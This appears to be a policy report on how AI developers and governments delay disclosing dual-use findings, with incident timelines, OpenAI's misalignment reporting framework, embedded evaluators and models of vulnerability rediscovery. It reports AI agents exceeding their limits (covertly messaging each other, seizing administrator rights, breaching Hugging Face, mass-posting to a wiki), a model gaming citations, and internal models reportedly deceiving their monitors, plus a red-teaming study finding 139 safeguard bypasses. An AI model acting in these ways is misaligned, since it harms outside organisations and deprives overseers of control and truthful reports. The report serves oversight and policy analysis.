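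### Contracts with evaluators

The agreement for the Hugging Face investigation allowed OpenAI to redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood still published a detailed report and discussed how much the redactions mattered.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which used nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies had to approve the text. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

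Both contracts affected how complete the reports were, but neither is known to have delayed one. A right to redact anything nonpublic is much broader than safety requires, since it covers trade secrets and unflattering facts as well as details an attacker could use. Some developers might also want an exit clause that would let them block the findings entirely, though the public would still learn that an assessment took place, when, and why. Charnock and colleagues accept that such a clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part but would also let them withhold the results they like least.

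### Late system cards

When a company publishes its test results with each new model, the timing of disclosure depends on its launch schedule. In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI did not keep to that schedule. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published the first model card for it, a short form of system card, 22 days later, on 16 April. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. It said none would follow because the model was not at the frontier, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

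Neither company gave a commercial reason, so the claim that commercial timing was the cause is an inference. But people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro during those 22 days, so withholding its test results could not keep the capability from attackers. Google said it had done the tests, so the need for time to study the model is a weak explanation. Most likely, Google launched the model without waiting for the documentation to be finished. OpenAI's reason is easier to defend, because a model that is weaker than others already on sale may add little risk, though readers had to take the company's word for that.

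Waiting for a system card can also delay findings made between releases. OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that its disclosures of unwanted model behaviour had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it had several cases for one report, or saved them for the next model's system card. This habit is unrelated to fixing the problems, and it may explain more of the delay than deliberate decisions to hide findings.

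### Embarrassment and legal exposure

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents posted to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their report on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Company officials had known about it and decided not to tell the public, according to a Reuters investigation described in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

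OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the posts because they did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Neither reason is that publication would have put anyone in danger. The reasons have some merit, since a company that runs thousands of agents cannot publish every odd thing they do. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also notes that the episode does not clearly fit the European code's categories of serious incident, and the code's deadlines cover reports to regulators rather than to the public. But the Business Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Several such cases look more like reluctance to publish bad news than like oversight.

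Legal risk gives companies another reason to say little. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states demanded that evidence be preserved and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web. Charnock and colleagues warn that courts or investigators may be able to demand board minutes and incident reports once a company has shared them with an evaluator. A careful lawyer might therefore advise a company to withhold the records that would show when it learned of a problem.

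### A finished study that the US government did not publish

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days looking for weaknesses in AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme, in collaboration with the AI safety organisation Humane Intelligence. The systems included Meta's Llama model and products from three smaller companies, and company representatives attended. The researchers found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. They wrote a report, but NIST never released it.

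The public learned of this ten months later from an August 2025 WIRED article, summarised in The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent department, Commerce, declined to comment. A participant separately confirmed part of the story in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, writing that the group's report documented the weaknesses and never came out. The participant notes that the month was January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

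There is good evidence that the report existed and stayed unpublished, but the evidence about why comes from unnamed people. A former NIST employee also told WIRED that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, which suggests that the change of president was not the only obstacle.

Safety concerns might justify withholding the 139 techniques, but not the whole report, since NIST could have published the number and general kinds of weakness without the techniques. The companies had people at the event, so they could learn of the weaknesses first without the report being withheld from the public. The researchers had also found some categories in NIST's own risk framework too vague to be useful. Attackers could not exploit that finding, and it would have helped with the framework revision that the administration's AI plan required in July 2025.

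A second political case, from June 2026, was more plausibly about safety. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing unnamed people, that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the government's testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the new executive order. An assessment that ranks models by hacking skill could help an attacker choose one. But the instruction applied to CAISI's assessments in general, and some officials saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control over testing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. CAISI kept testing models internally, so unpublished findings continued to accumulate.

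Even the government's framework for testing advanced models was secret. Officials had finalised it by the beginning of August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the government was asking companies to show, even after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review.

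### When AI agents and their users reached real systems

When a model gets into a real computer system, that is a dual-use finding because it shows the model can do what both security testers and criminals do. These events are also easier to date than laboratory results because outsiders sometimes notice them. The table includes some milder cases, in which agents used public websites without permission. A dash means that the published accounts used here don't give the date.

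| Case | When it happened | Developer knew | Those affected heard | Public heard | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies used Claude against about 30 organisations | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | During the investigation that followed | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | Probably after mid-March 2026 | – | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
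| OpenAI agents shared files over the public internet | April 2026 | – | – | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | – | – | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents posted on a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before September 2026 | – | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents gained control of systems inside the company | From May 2026 | 4 July 2026 | 4 July 2026 | 5 August 2026 | OpenAI |
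| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face |

A developer may disclose an event late because it was slow to notice, slow to tell, or both. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was mainly slow to notice. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It disclosed its part before the end of July, at most 11 days after finding out. In a fuller account in August, OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by more than the few days that a stricter disclosure rule would have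 saved.

OpenAI was late both to detect and to disclose the internal events that preceded that breach. From May, agents in separate tests left one another messages without the company noticing. An outage on 4 July alerted OpenAI that agents had obtained administrator rights, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Detection therefore took five to nine weeks, depending on when in May the messages began. OpenAI's researchers described the events at a security conference on 5 August, 32 days after the outage.

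OpenAI had withdrawn the agents' rights and repaired the affected system before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so repair can account for about a week of those 32 days. Investigating the larger breach probably took up much of the rest, but it does not explain why OpenAI said nothing in the week before that breach. An announcement that week might not have protected Hugging Face, since nobody knew it would be the target, but other developers would have learned that their own test agents might be doing the same.

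Anthropic's espionage case comes closest to proper coordinated disclosure. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company said it detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. Meanwhile it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It told the public on 13 November, about 59 days after detection and some seven weeks after the ten-day investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether those seven weeks went to police work, careful writing or waiting for a convenient publication date, so they can't tell how much of the delay was for safety. Anthropic warned the known victims early, but organisations that the group might have attacked next had to wait for the public report.

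The available dates are not enough to determine how much of the delay in disclosing Anthropic's own test breaches was for safety. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the misconfigured tests went back to April, so the oldest breach could have been three to four months old when Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July.

The delay in OpenAI's oldest case can be roughly divided between late detection and late disclosure. The company dated the case to October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says all six cases published in September were observed in the previous six months. If both are accurate, nobody at OpenAI noticed the October incident until mid-March at the earliest. Late detection would then account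 for at least four and a half months of the delay, and late disclosure for at most six. The case doesn't seem to have needed long secrecy, since the model had only uploaded its own answer to give itself something to cite.

The Indian Express says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI appears most often in the table partly because it has published the most cases, so judging developers by their number of rows would be unfair to it. The table must also understate the usual delay, because it omits incidents that are still secret.

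### What Axios reported about unreleased models

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. According to Yeni Şafak, the report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew of internal discussions. The sources said the most advanced internal systems gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

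In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and reports that the company might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. These replies are consistent with the general concern, but they do not confirm the sources' claims about deceptive models.

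Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some of the sources also feared executives would put profit before safety, and felt the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The accusation is hard to assess because the sources are anonymous and may be unusually worried, and because the companies hold the test results that could settle it.

If the sources are right, these are the findings that current practice lets companies keep private the longest, since a model that stays internal needs no system card. The public instead hears from anonymous employees, whose claims outsiders can't check. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that Americans deserved to hear from those employees directly.

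Companies can describe a model they do not plan to release. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an internal model called Model 2 was noticeably better than its predecessors at many tasks and that staff used it heavily for coding and producing data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The description was short and nobody outside the company could test it, but it revealed nothing that would help a thief or an attacker. Companies could probably publish a similar paragraph about every important internal model without compromising safety.

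### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, eleven days after it confirmed the wiki episode, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing *misalignment*, which it defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. It works as follows:

1. Any employee can flag a possible case.
2. Safety and alignment staff establish what happened, what they still do not know and whether it affected anyone outside the company.
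3. They decide whether the case warrants publication and assign it to one of three tracks.
4. OpenAI publishes a report on the cases it has chosen.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines.

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
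| Large investigation | Complex, and may involve warning third parties | None |

Under these targets, even if OpenAI noticed the October upload only in March, it would have published a report within 12 business days, by early April, more than five months before it actually did. The framework also lets OpenAI report a behaviour before fixing it. The convention in software is to wait for a patch, but reporting earlier seems reasonable in cases like this one, where the report gives an attacker very little to use.

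The most serious cases have no deadline. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone to the large-investigation track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). A complete account of such an incident takes time, and the company may have to warn others first, but a fixed deadline for a short notice would not interfere with either. Without that deadline, staff who want to postpone an awkward report have a reason to call the investigation large.

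A deadline of six business days from the outage on Saturday 4 July would have fallen on 13 July, the last day of the attack on Hugging Face. Even a prompt report on the fastest track could therefore have come too late to help anyone prepare.

Company staff also still decide which cases the public sees. OpenAI had judged the wiki episode too similar to earlier behaviour to be worth reporting, and under the framework its staff could make the same judgement again. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. A simple improvement would be to publish how many cases staff flag and how many they decide not to disclose.

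The framework covers less than its publicity might suggest. A model that helps someone design a dangerous virus at their request is following instructions, so the result need not count as misalignment. The new deadlines would therefore not apply to most of the dual-use findings that companies make in ordinary capability tests, and those findings would still go unpublished until a system card came out.

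### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded assessments* take some of these decisions away from the developer. Independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, get roughly the same access to its internal systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

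How much the public learns depends on the terms of publication. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| What evaluators publish | What the public can learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that an assessment took place |
| A statement that it occurred | The developer, the purpose and the dates |
| A summary report | Main findings, recommendations, limits and the access evaluators had |
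| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and reasoning as well |

A bare statement that an assessment took place may mislead readers, who could take it as a sign that the company passed. A summary gives readers conclusions without enough evidence to judge them. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could correct errors and redact sensitive information within narrow limits, but the evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

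Amodei has proposed limits of this kind, under which a developer could remove material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Of these grounds for removal, only security is clearly about safety. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal, especially if the company decides what it means. The evaluators' statement about whether a redaction matters is therefore an important safeguard, because it at least lets readers know when something they needed is missing.

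A quarterly report is slow compared with OpenAI's six-day target. If findings arrive evenly through the quarter, the average wait is about six and a half weeks and the longest is about 13, not counting the developer's review. The longest wait is close to the 90 days that software engineers allow, and much longer than Anthropic needed for its fastest repair. Brief notices between quarterly reports would shorten the wait for serious findings.

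Embedded evaluators could also establish when the company first knew of a problem, which outsiders have rarely been able to do. With access to incident logs and internal messages, they could compare the day staff flagged a problem with the day the company published it. This would fill in several of the dates missing from the table of incidents. OpenAI's framework cannot provide this information independently, because the company that has to meet the deadline also tracks the time.

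Under this arrangement, evaluators who depend on a company for future work may soften their findings, and staff may move awkward conversations to channels the evaluators cannot see. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosure of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with a developer. The bigger problem is that participation is voluntary, so a company can refuse terms it dislikes.

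### What the remedies would change

Neither remedy would remove every cause of delay, even if companies followed both faithfully.

| Cause of delay | OpenAI's framework | Embedded evaluators with detailed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Allows publication before a full fix | Could check when the repair was finished |
| Study time | Limits it, except in large investigations | Could report unfinished work each quarter |
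| Contracts | No effect | Removes the cause only if the developer cannot block findings |
| Commercial timing | Ends the wait for a system card in misalignment cases | Sets publication dates that do not depend on launches |
| Embarrassment and legal exposure | Small effect, because staff choose the cases | Reduces embarrassment as a cause, but lawyers can still withhold privileged material |
| Politics | No effect | Small effect, though private evaluators may publish what a government will not |

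Embedded evaluators would do more to reduce the delays that have least to do with safety, as long as their contracts contain no exit clause. OpenAI's framework would do more to reduce delays from ordinary slowness, which is probably common. The two would work better together, with evaluators checking which cases the company had flagged and which it had left out.

They would still leave out findings about what a model can do when it behaves as intended. OpenAI's framework does not cover such findings, and the minimum programme that Charnock and colleagues recommend covers only agent monitoring, security controls and alignment, though they want evaluators to look at other areas later. Capability tests on unreleased models would be a good first addition, with the headline result published in the next quarterly report whether or not the company plans to release the model.

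## How much time a delay buys and whether it is used

A delay protects people only if defences improve before someone else rediscovers the finding, so its value depends on how quickly each happens. Researchers have measured both speeds for software flaws, though imperfectly. For most other AI findings, they have only rough proxies.

### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that someone else is equally likely to reach the finding in any given week, however long it has been secret. If λ is the rate of rediscovery, the chance that nobody else has the finding after time *t* is

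e^(−λ*t*)

where e is about 2.718. The average wait until rediscovery is 1/λ.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated this rate in 2017 from a private collection of zero-day flaws. CyberScoop reports that other people had discovered about 5.7% of them after a year, so e^(−λ) = 0.943 and λ is about 0.059 per year. On these figures, the chance that nobody else will have found a flaw by the usual software disclosure deadline of 90 days, or 0.247 years, is e^(−0.059 × 0.247), which is about 99%.

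AI capabilities seem to spread much faster. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. If rediscovery also took four months on average, λ would be 0.25 per month. The chance that nobody else had rediscovered the finding would then be about 48% after 90 days and 8% after ten months. The Paraphrase team kept its work confidential for ten months.

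| Assumed speed of rediscovery | Still exclusive after 90 days | Still exclusive after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND, software flaws) | 99% | 95% |
| Seven months on average | 66% | 24% |
| Four months on average (Epoch AI, open models) | 48% | 8% |

The middle row uses the slow end of a range for hacking skills. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found leading open models performing about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the institute had measured that lag at six to ten months.

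The rows based on model lags are only illustrations. Epoch's four months is the gap in general capability, measured by an index that combines many tests, and a particular skill can spread faster or slower. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The trend also depends on the measure. The gap in hacking skills appears to have narrowed, based on the institute's figures, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

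Someone also has to run the right test on a comparable model and notice the result, so rediscovering a finding could take much longer than four months. But a rival company with a closed model may rediscover it sooner than any open developer. The lag also need not be random. If open models always arrived exactly four months later, a finding that depended on them would be completely exclusive after 90 days and not exclusive at all after ten months.

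### How far to trust the software figures

RAND's data fit the constant rate only roughly. At 5.7% a year, others would find 1.4% of the flaws within 90 days and 56% within 14 years, but CyberScoop gives RAND's figures as 0.87% and 40%. Exploits, which are working tools that use a flaw, lasted 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more, according to The Intercept (2017). These shares are fairly close to the roughly 20% and 23% expected from a constant rate with the same average.

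The Intercept also reports that RAND found no pattern to which exploits lasted. Severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones, nor did flaws in widely available programs disappear sooner than others. A finder therefore can't tell by looking at a flaw whether it will stay secret for a month or a decade.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that prompt disclosure brings relatively little benefit if government agencies see rates of rediscovery similar to RAND's. But it also calls RAND's collection of flaws small and possibly unusual, and points out that RAND measured only how often flaws became public. That count leaves out the cases that worry critics most, in which an intelligence agency or a criminal group finds the same flaw and says nothing. The true rate of rediscovery must therefore be at least somewhat higher than the one RAND observed.

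Other data give higher rates. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. Over 13% of all Android flaws were therefore rediscovered in the first month, far more than would be expected at a constant rate.

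The early cluster probably arises because many people search popular software at the same time, with similar tools and often for a cash reward. Ablon stresses in slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) that the percentage can depend heavily on the interval examined, so the two studies may disagree partly because they counted differently. AI findings resemble Chrome bugs more than those in RAND's private collection, since several companies run similar tests on similar models. If so, most of the risk comes early, and a finder who has kept a secret for six months may be safer than the simple model predicts.

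All these figures also date from before AI models could search for flaws in bulk. If thousands of people can use the same model to search the same program, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the estimate of 5.7% a year may now be far too low.

### Why a deadline can speed up repairs

How quickly a vendor fixes a flaw depends partly on the disclosure deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software vendor and a planner acting in the public interest, such as a computer emergency response team. The planner decides how long to wait before publishing the flaw, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The paper shows that the vendor typically patches later than is best for society. The planner should therefore shorten the wait to get an earlier patch, and in some cases the vendor then releases the patch on the day of disclosure.

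In a made-up example, rushed work costs more, so patching a flaw in *t* weeks costs the vendor 100/*t* thousand dollars. Until it is patched, the flaw costs $4,000 a week in total, and the vendor bears a quarter of that through lost business. The vendor's own cost, 100/*t* + *t* thousand dollars, is lowest at ten weeks, while the total cost, 100/*t* + 4*t*, is lowest at five. If the planner announces that it will publish in week five, and publication would raise the vendor's own losses to $10,000 a week, the vendor's cost is lowest if it patches in exactly five weeks.

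Arora and colleagues also find that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. When some users in their model can protect themselves with work-arounds, such as switching off the faulty feature, the planner has more leverage, so the best protected period is shorter. But work-arounds can raise the total cost, because users who have them impose costs on those who don't.

Publishing early speeds up a patch only if the vendor can work faster. If a volunteer cannot finish a patch before week 12, publishing in week 5 exposes users for seven weeks without getting them the patch any sooner.

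The value of a delay also depends on attackers' costs. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker, in which releasing an update also reveals the flaw. It finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could search for unknown flaws cheaply. An announcement gives little away to a hacker who would soon have found the flaw anyway. AI models that search for flaws lower this cost, which strengthens the case for early disclosure, at least where a patch exists.

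### The race between repair and rediscovery

Commey's model puts the two speeds together. It concerns whether to withhold an AI model, but the race has the same form when someone withholds a finding. Selected defenders get the model first, and their head start counts only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before general release. If defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ and the private window lasts for time τ, the chance of a useful head start is

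μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction on the left is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's example shows that a long delay can be nearly useless. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Even an endless window would succeed only 11.1% of the time.

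Putting the two rediscovery rates from earlier into the formula, with a 90-day window, gives the following chances that defenders finish in time.

| Average time to deploy the defence | Rediscovery in four months on average | Rediscovery at RAND's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 90% | Over 99% |
| Four months | 39% | 52% |
| One year | 16% | 22% |

In a 90-day window, the speed of repair matters much more than the speed of rediscovery. If the defence takes a year, keeping the secret almost perfectly raises the chance of success only from 16% to 22%, because most defenders are still working when the window closes. Someone who wants a 90-day delay to be useful would therefore usually do better to spend money on repairs, although supporters of delay tend to argue about how long a secret will keep.

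Commey then compares four policies: keeping a model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before an open release, releasing it openly with safeguards, and releasing it openly with few restrictions. Four assumptions shape the comparison:

- The company keeps to the policy it announces.
- Each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant and does not depend on what other groups do.
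- A substitute is either good enough or useless.
- Benefits and harms count for less the later they come, and open release carries an extra one-off cost because nobody can recall the copies.

In Commey's baseline case, sophisticated adversaries need about 1.05 years to find a substitute, ordinary defenders need 1.43 years, and selected defenders need about five months to deploy what they are given. The best policy is a private window of 1.72 years followed by open release, which has a 72% chance of giving defenders a useful head start. This policy only narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. The 1.72-year window is also close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

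The ranking changes easily with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of them, open release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the private window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Narrower ranges cut the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%.

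Asking who gets delayed is more useful than the ranking. A state agency can steal a model or build its own, while a small hospital or a volunteer programmer may have no alternative. When adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, secrecy prolongs the adversaries' advantage. On the baseline figures, which assume the model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release would leave the average sophisticated adversary better off a year later by 39% of the capability and the average defender by 50%, because more of the adversaries would have had it without the release. Opportunistic attackers have few other routes to the capability, so release gives them almost the full benefit. The private window or controlled access is therefore the better choice when such attackers are numerous.

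Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Project Glasswing provides some evidence on the latter.

### Project Glasswing from April to November 2026

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that about six weeks after the launch, the roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

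Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes running totals for them. The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures come from Anthropic.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
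| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

When Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", it means disclosed to the maintainers, not the public. The November totals include flaws found by other Claude models.

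The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

In May it was too early to draw conclusions, because most reports were still well within their 90-day deadline. By November the oldest 1,596 reports had all been with maintainers for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from those reports, 967 would still have had no known patch. Some of these reports were probably false alarms, since Anthropic had sent most of them without outside review. Still, hundreds of real flaws seem to have had no known patch after the usual deadline.

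### Checking, reporting and repairing

Much of the backlog builds up before maintainers hear about the flaws. Outside firms must first reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November they had reviewed 17% of the possible flaws and confirmed over 4,000 that had not gone to maintainers through this route. Some of those were already known from other people's reports, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. In May, 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were waiting to be reported.

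Keeping a flaw secret does nothing useful while it is in that queue, because the maintainer cannot start on a repair and anyone who rediscovers the flaw can use it. Coordinated disclosure therefore depends on keeping this period, from *t*₁ to *t*₂, short.

Anthropic sends other flaws straight to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at their request. This warns them sooner but leaves them to weed out false alarms. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor reports written with AI. They had acknowledged 91% of Anthropic's reports by May but 71% by November, and the number without a reply rose from 145 to 1,452. This tenfold rise suggests that many maintainers can't keep up, although some may have read reports without replying.

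Some maintainers asked Anthropic in spring to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Their request is reasonable, because a maintainer who can repair two flaws a month won't produce more patches if sent 20 at once. The deadlines for all 20 would also start together, and most would pass before the flaws were repaired. With slower reporting, the maintainer may not learn of the worst flaw until later, so the order of reports matters a great deal.

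Anthropic had tried to prioritize serious flaws, and maintainers seem to have done the same. By 22 May they had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity and 22 (2%) of the other 1,066. The low overall figure therefore makes the response look somewhat worse than it was.

Anthropic says a flaw of high or critical severity takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only finished patches, which would leave out the slowest cases because they were still open. Two weeks is therefore better read as the time a repair takes once someone starts work on it.

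The totals also leave out some repairs. When maintainers fix a flaw without publishing a notice, Anthropic has to find the fix by scanning the code with Claude, and nobody has published an estimate of how many fixes it misses. If Anthropic had missed as many patches as it counted, the November share would be about 25%, and most of the reported flaws would still be open. The backlog could be an ordinary explanation for the gap between reports and patches that Schneier found fishy.

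Organisations that own their code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to their fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Anthropic has an interest in these success stories, and it has not said how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have patches. The pattern is still plausible, because a company with paid engineers can start fixing flaws at once, while reports to a project run by a few volunteers mostly pile up.

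The delay therefore helped some defenders a good deal, but it did much less for open-source projects, which many other organisations rely on. To get more from the same delay, Anthropic and its partners would have to pay for more reviewers and maintainers. They have started by working with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process bug reports.

### Whether public models find the same flaws

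A private head start is of little use if attackers can already find the same flaws with a public model. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that these models are worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. Anthropic sells access to both kinds of model, so it benefits if people believe that the public ones are useful and that Mythos Preview is better.

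The Firefox figures suggest that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in version 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in version 148 with Opus 4.6. However, the two searches covered different versions of the browser, and Mozilla's engineers may have looked harder or become more skilled in between. XBOW, a security company, called Mythos a "significant step up" on its own test of attacks on websites. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no commercial interest in the result, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks.

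GPT-5.5 weakens the case that Mythos was far ahead. OpenAI released it on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on most of the academic exploit-writing tests that Anthropic cited, whose development Anthropic had supported. It also suggests that models with similar skills were probably already available to the public. In the dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic stressed what GPT-5.5 could find. Those flaws were minor, so this is compatible with its earlier claim that Mythos was far ahead, but each claim suited the company when it made it.

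None of these comparisons shows how many of the same flaws two models would find. An independent tester could measure this by giving public models the old code from projects whose flaws Anthropic has now revealed, without saying where to look. The models must have been trained before the flaws became public. If they found 80% of the flaws, withholding Mythos would have protected rather little. If they found 5%, the head start was real, though most open-source maintainers had not yet been able to use it.

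Anthropic's announcement of the headline finding in April also helped defenders. According to Anthropic, Project Glasswing prompted many other organisations to search their own code with public models. These organisations would probably have started later if Anthropic had said nothing until its partners finished.

### How fast attackers use published flaws

Once a flaw is public, attackers no longer need to rediscover it, and users have to install the patch before attackers exploit it. In 2008, Arora and colleagues began from the observation that most cyberattacks exploit known flaws. Attackers still have the same reason to use them, since a published flaw shows exactly what to try on anyone who has not installed the patch.

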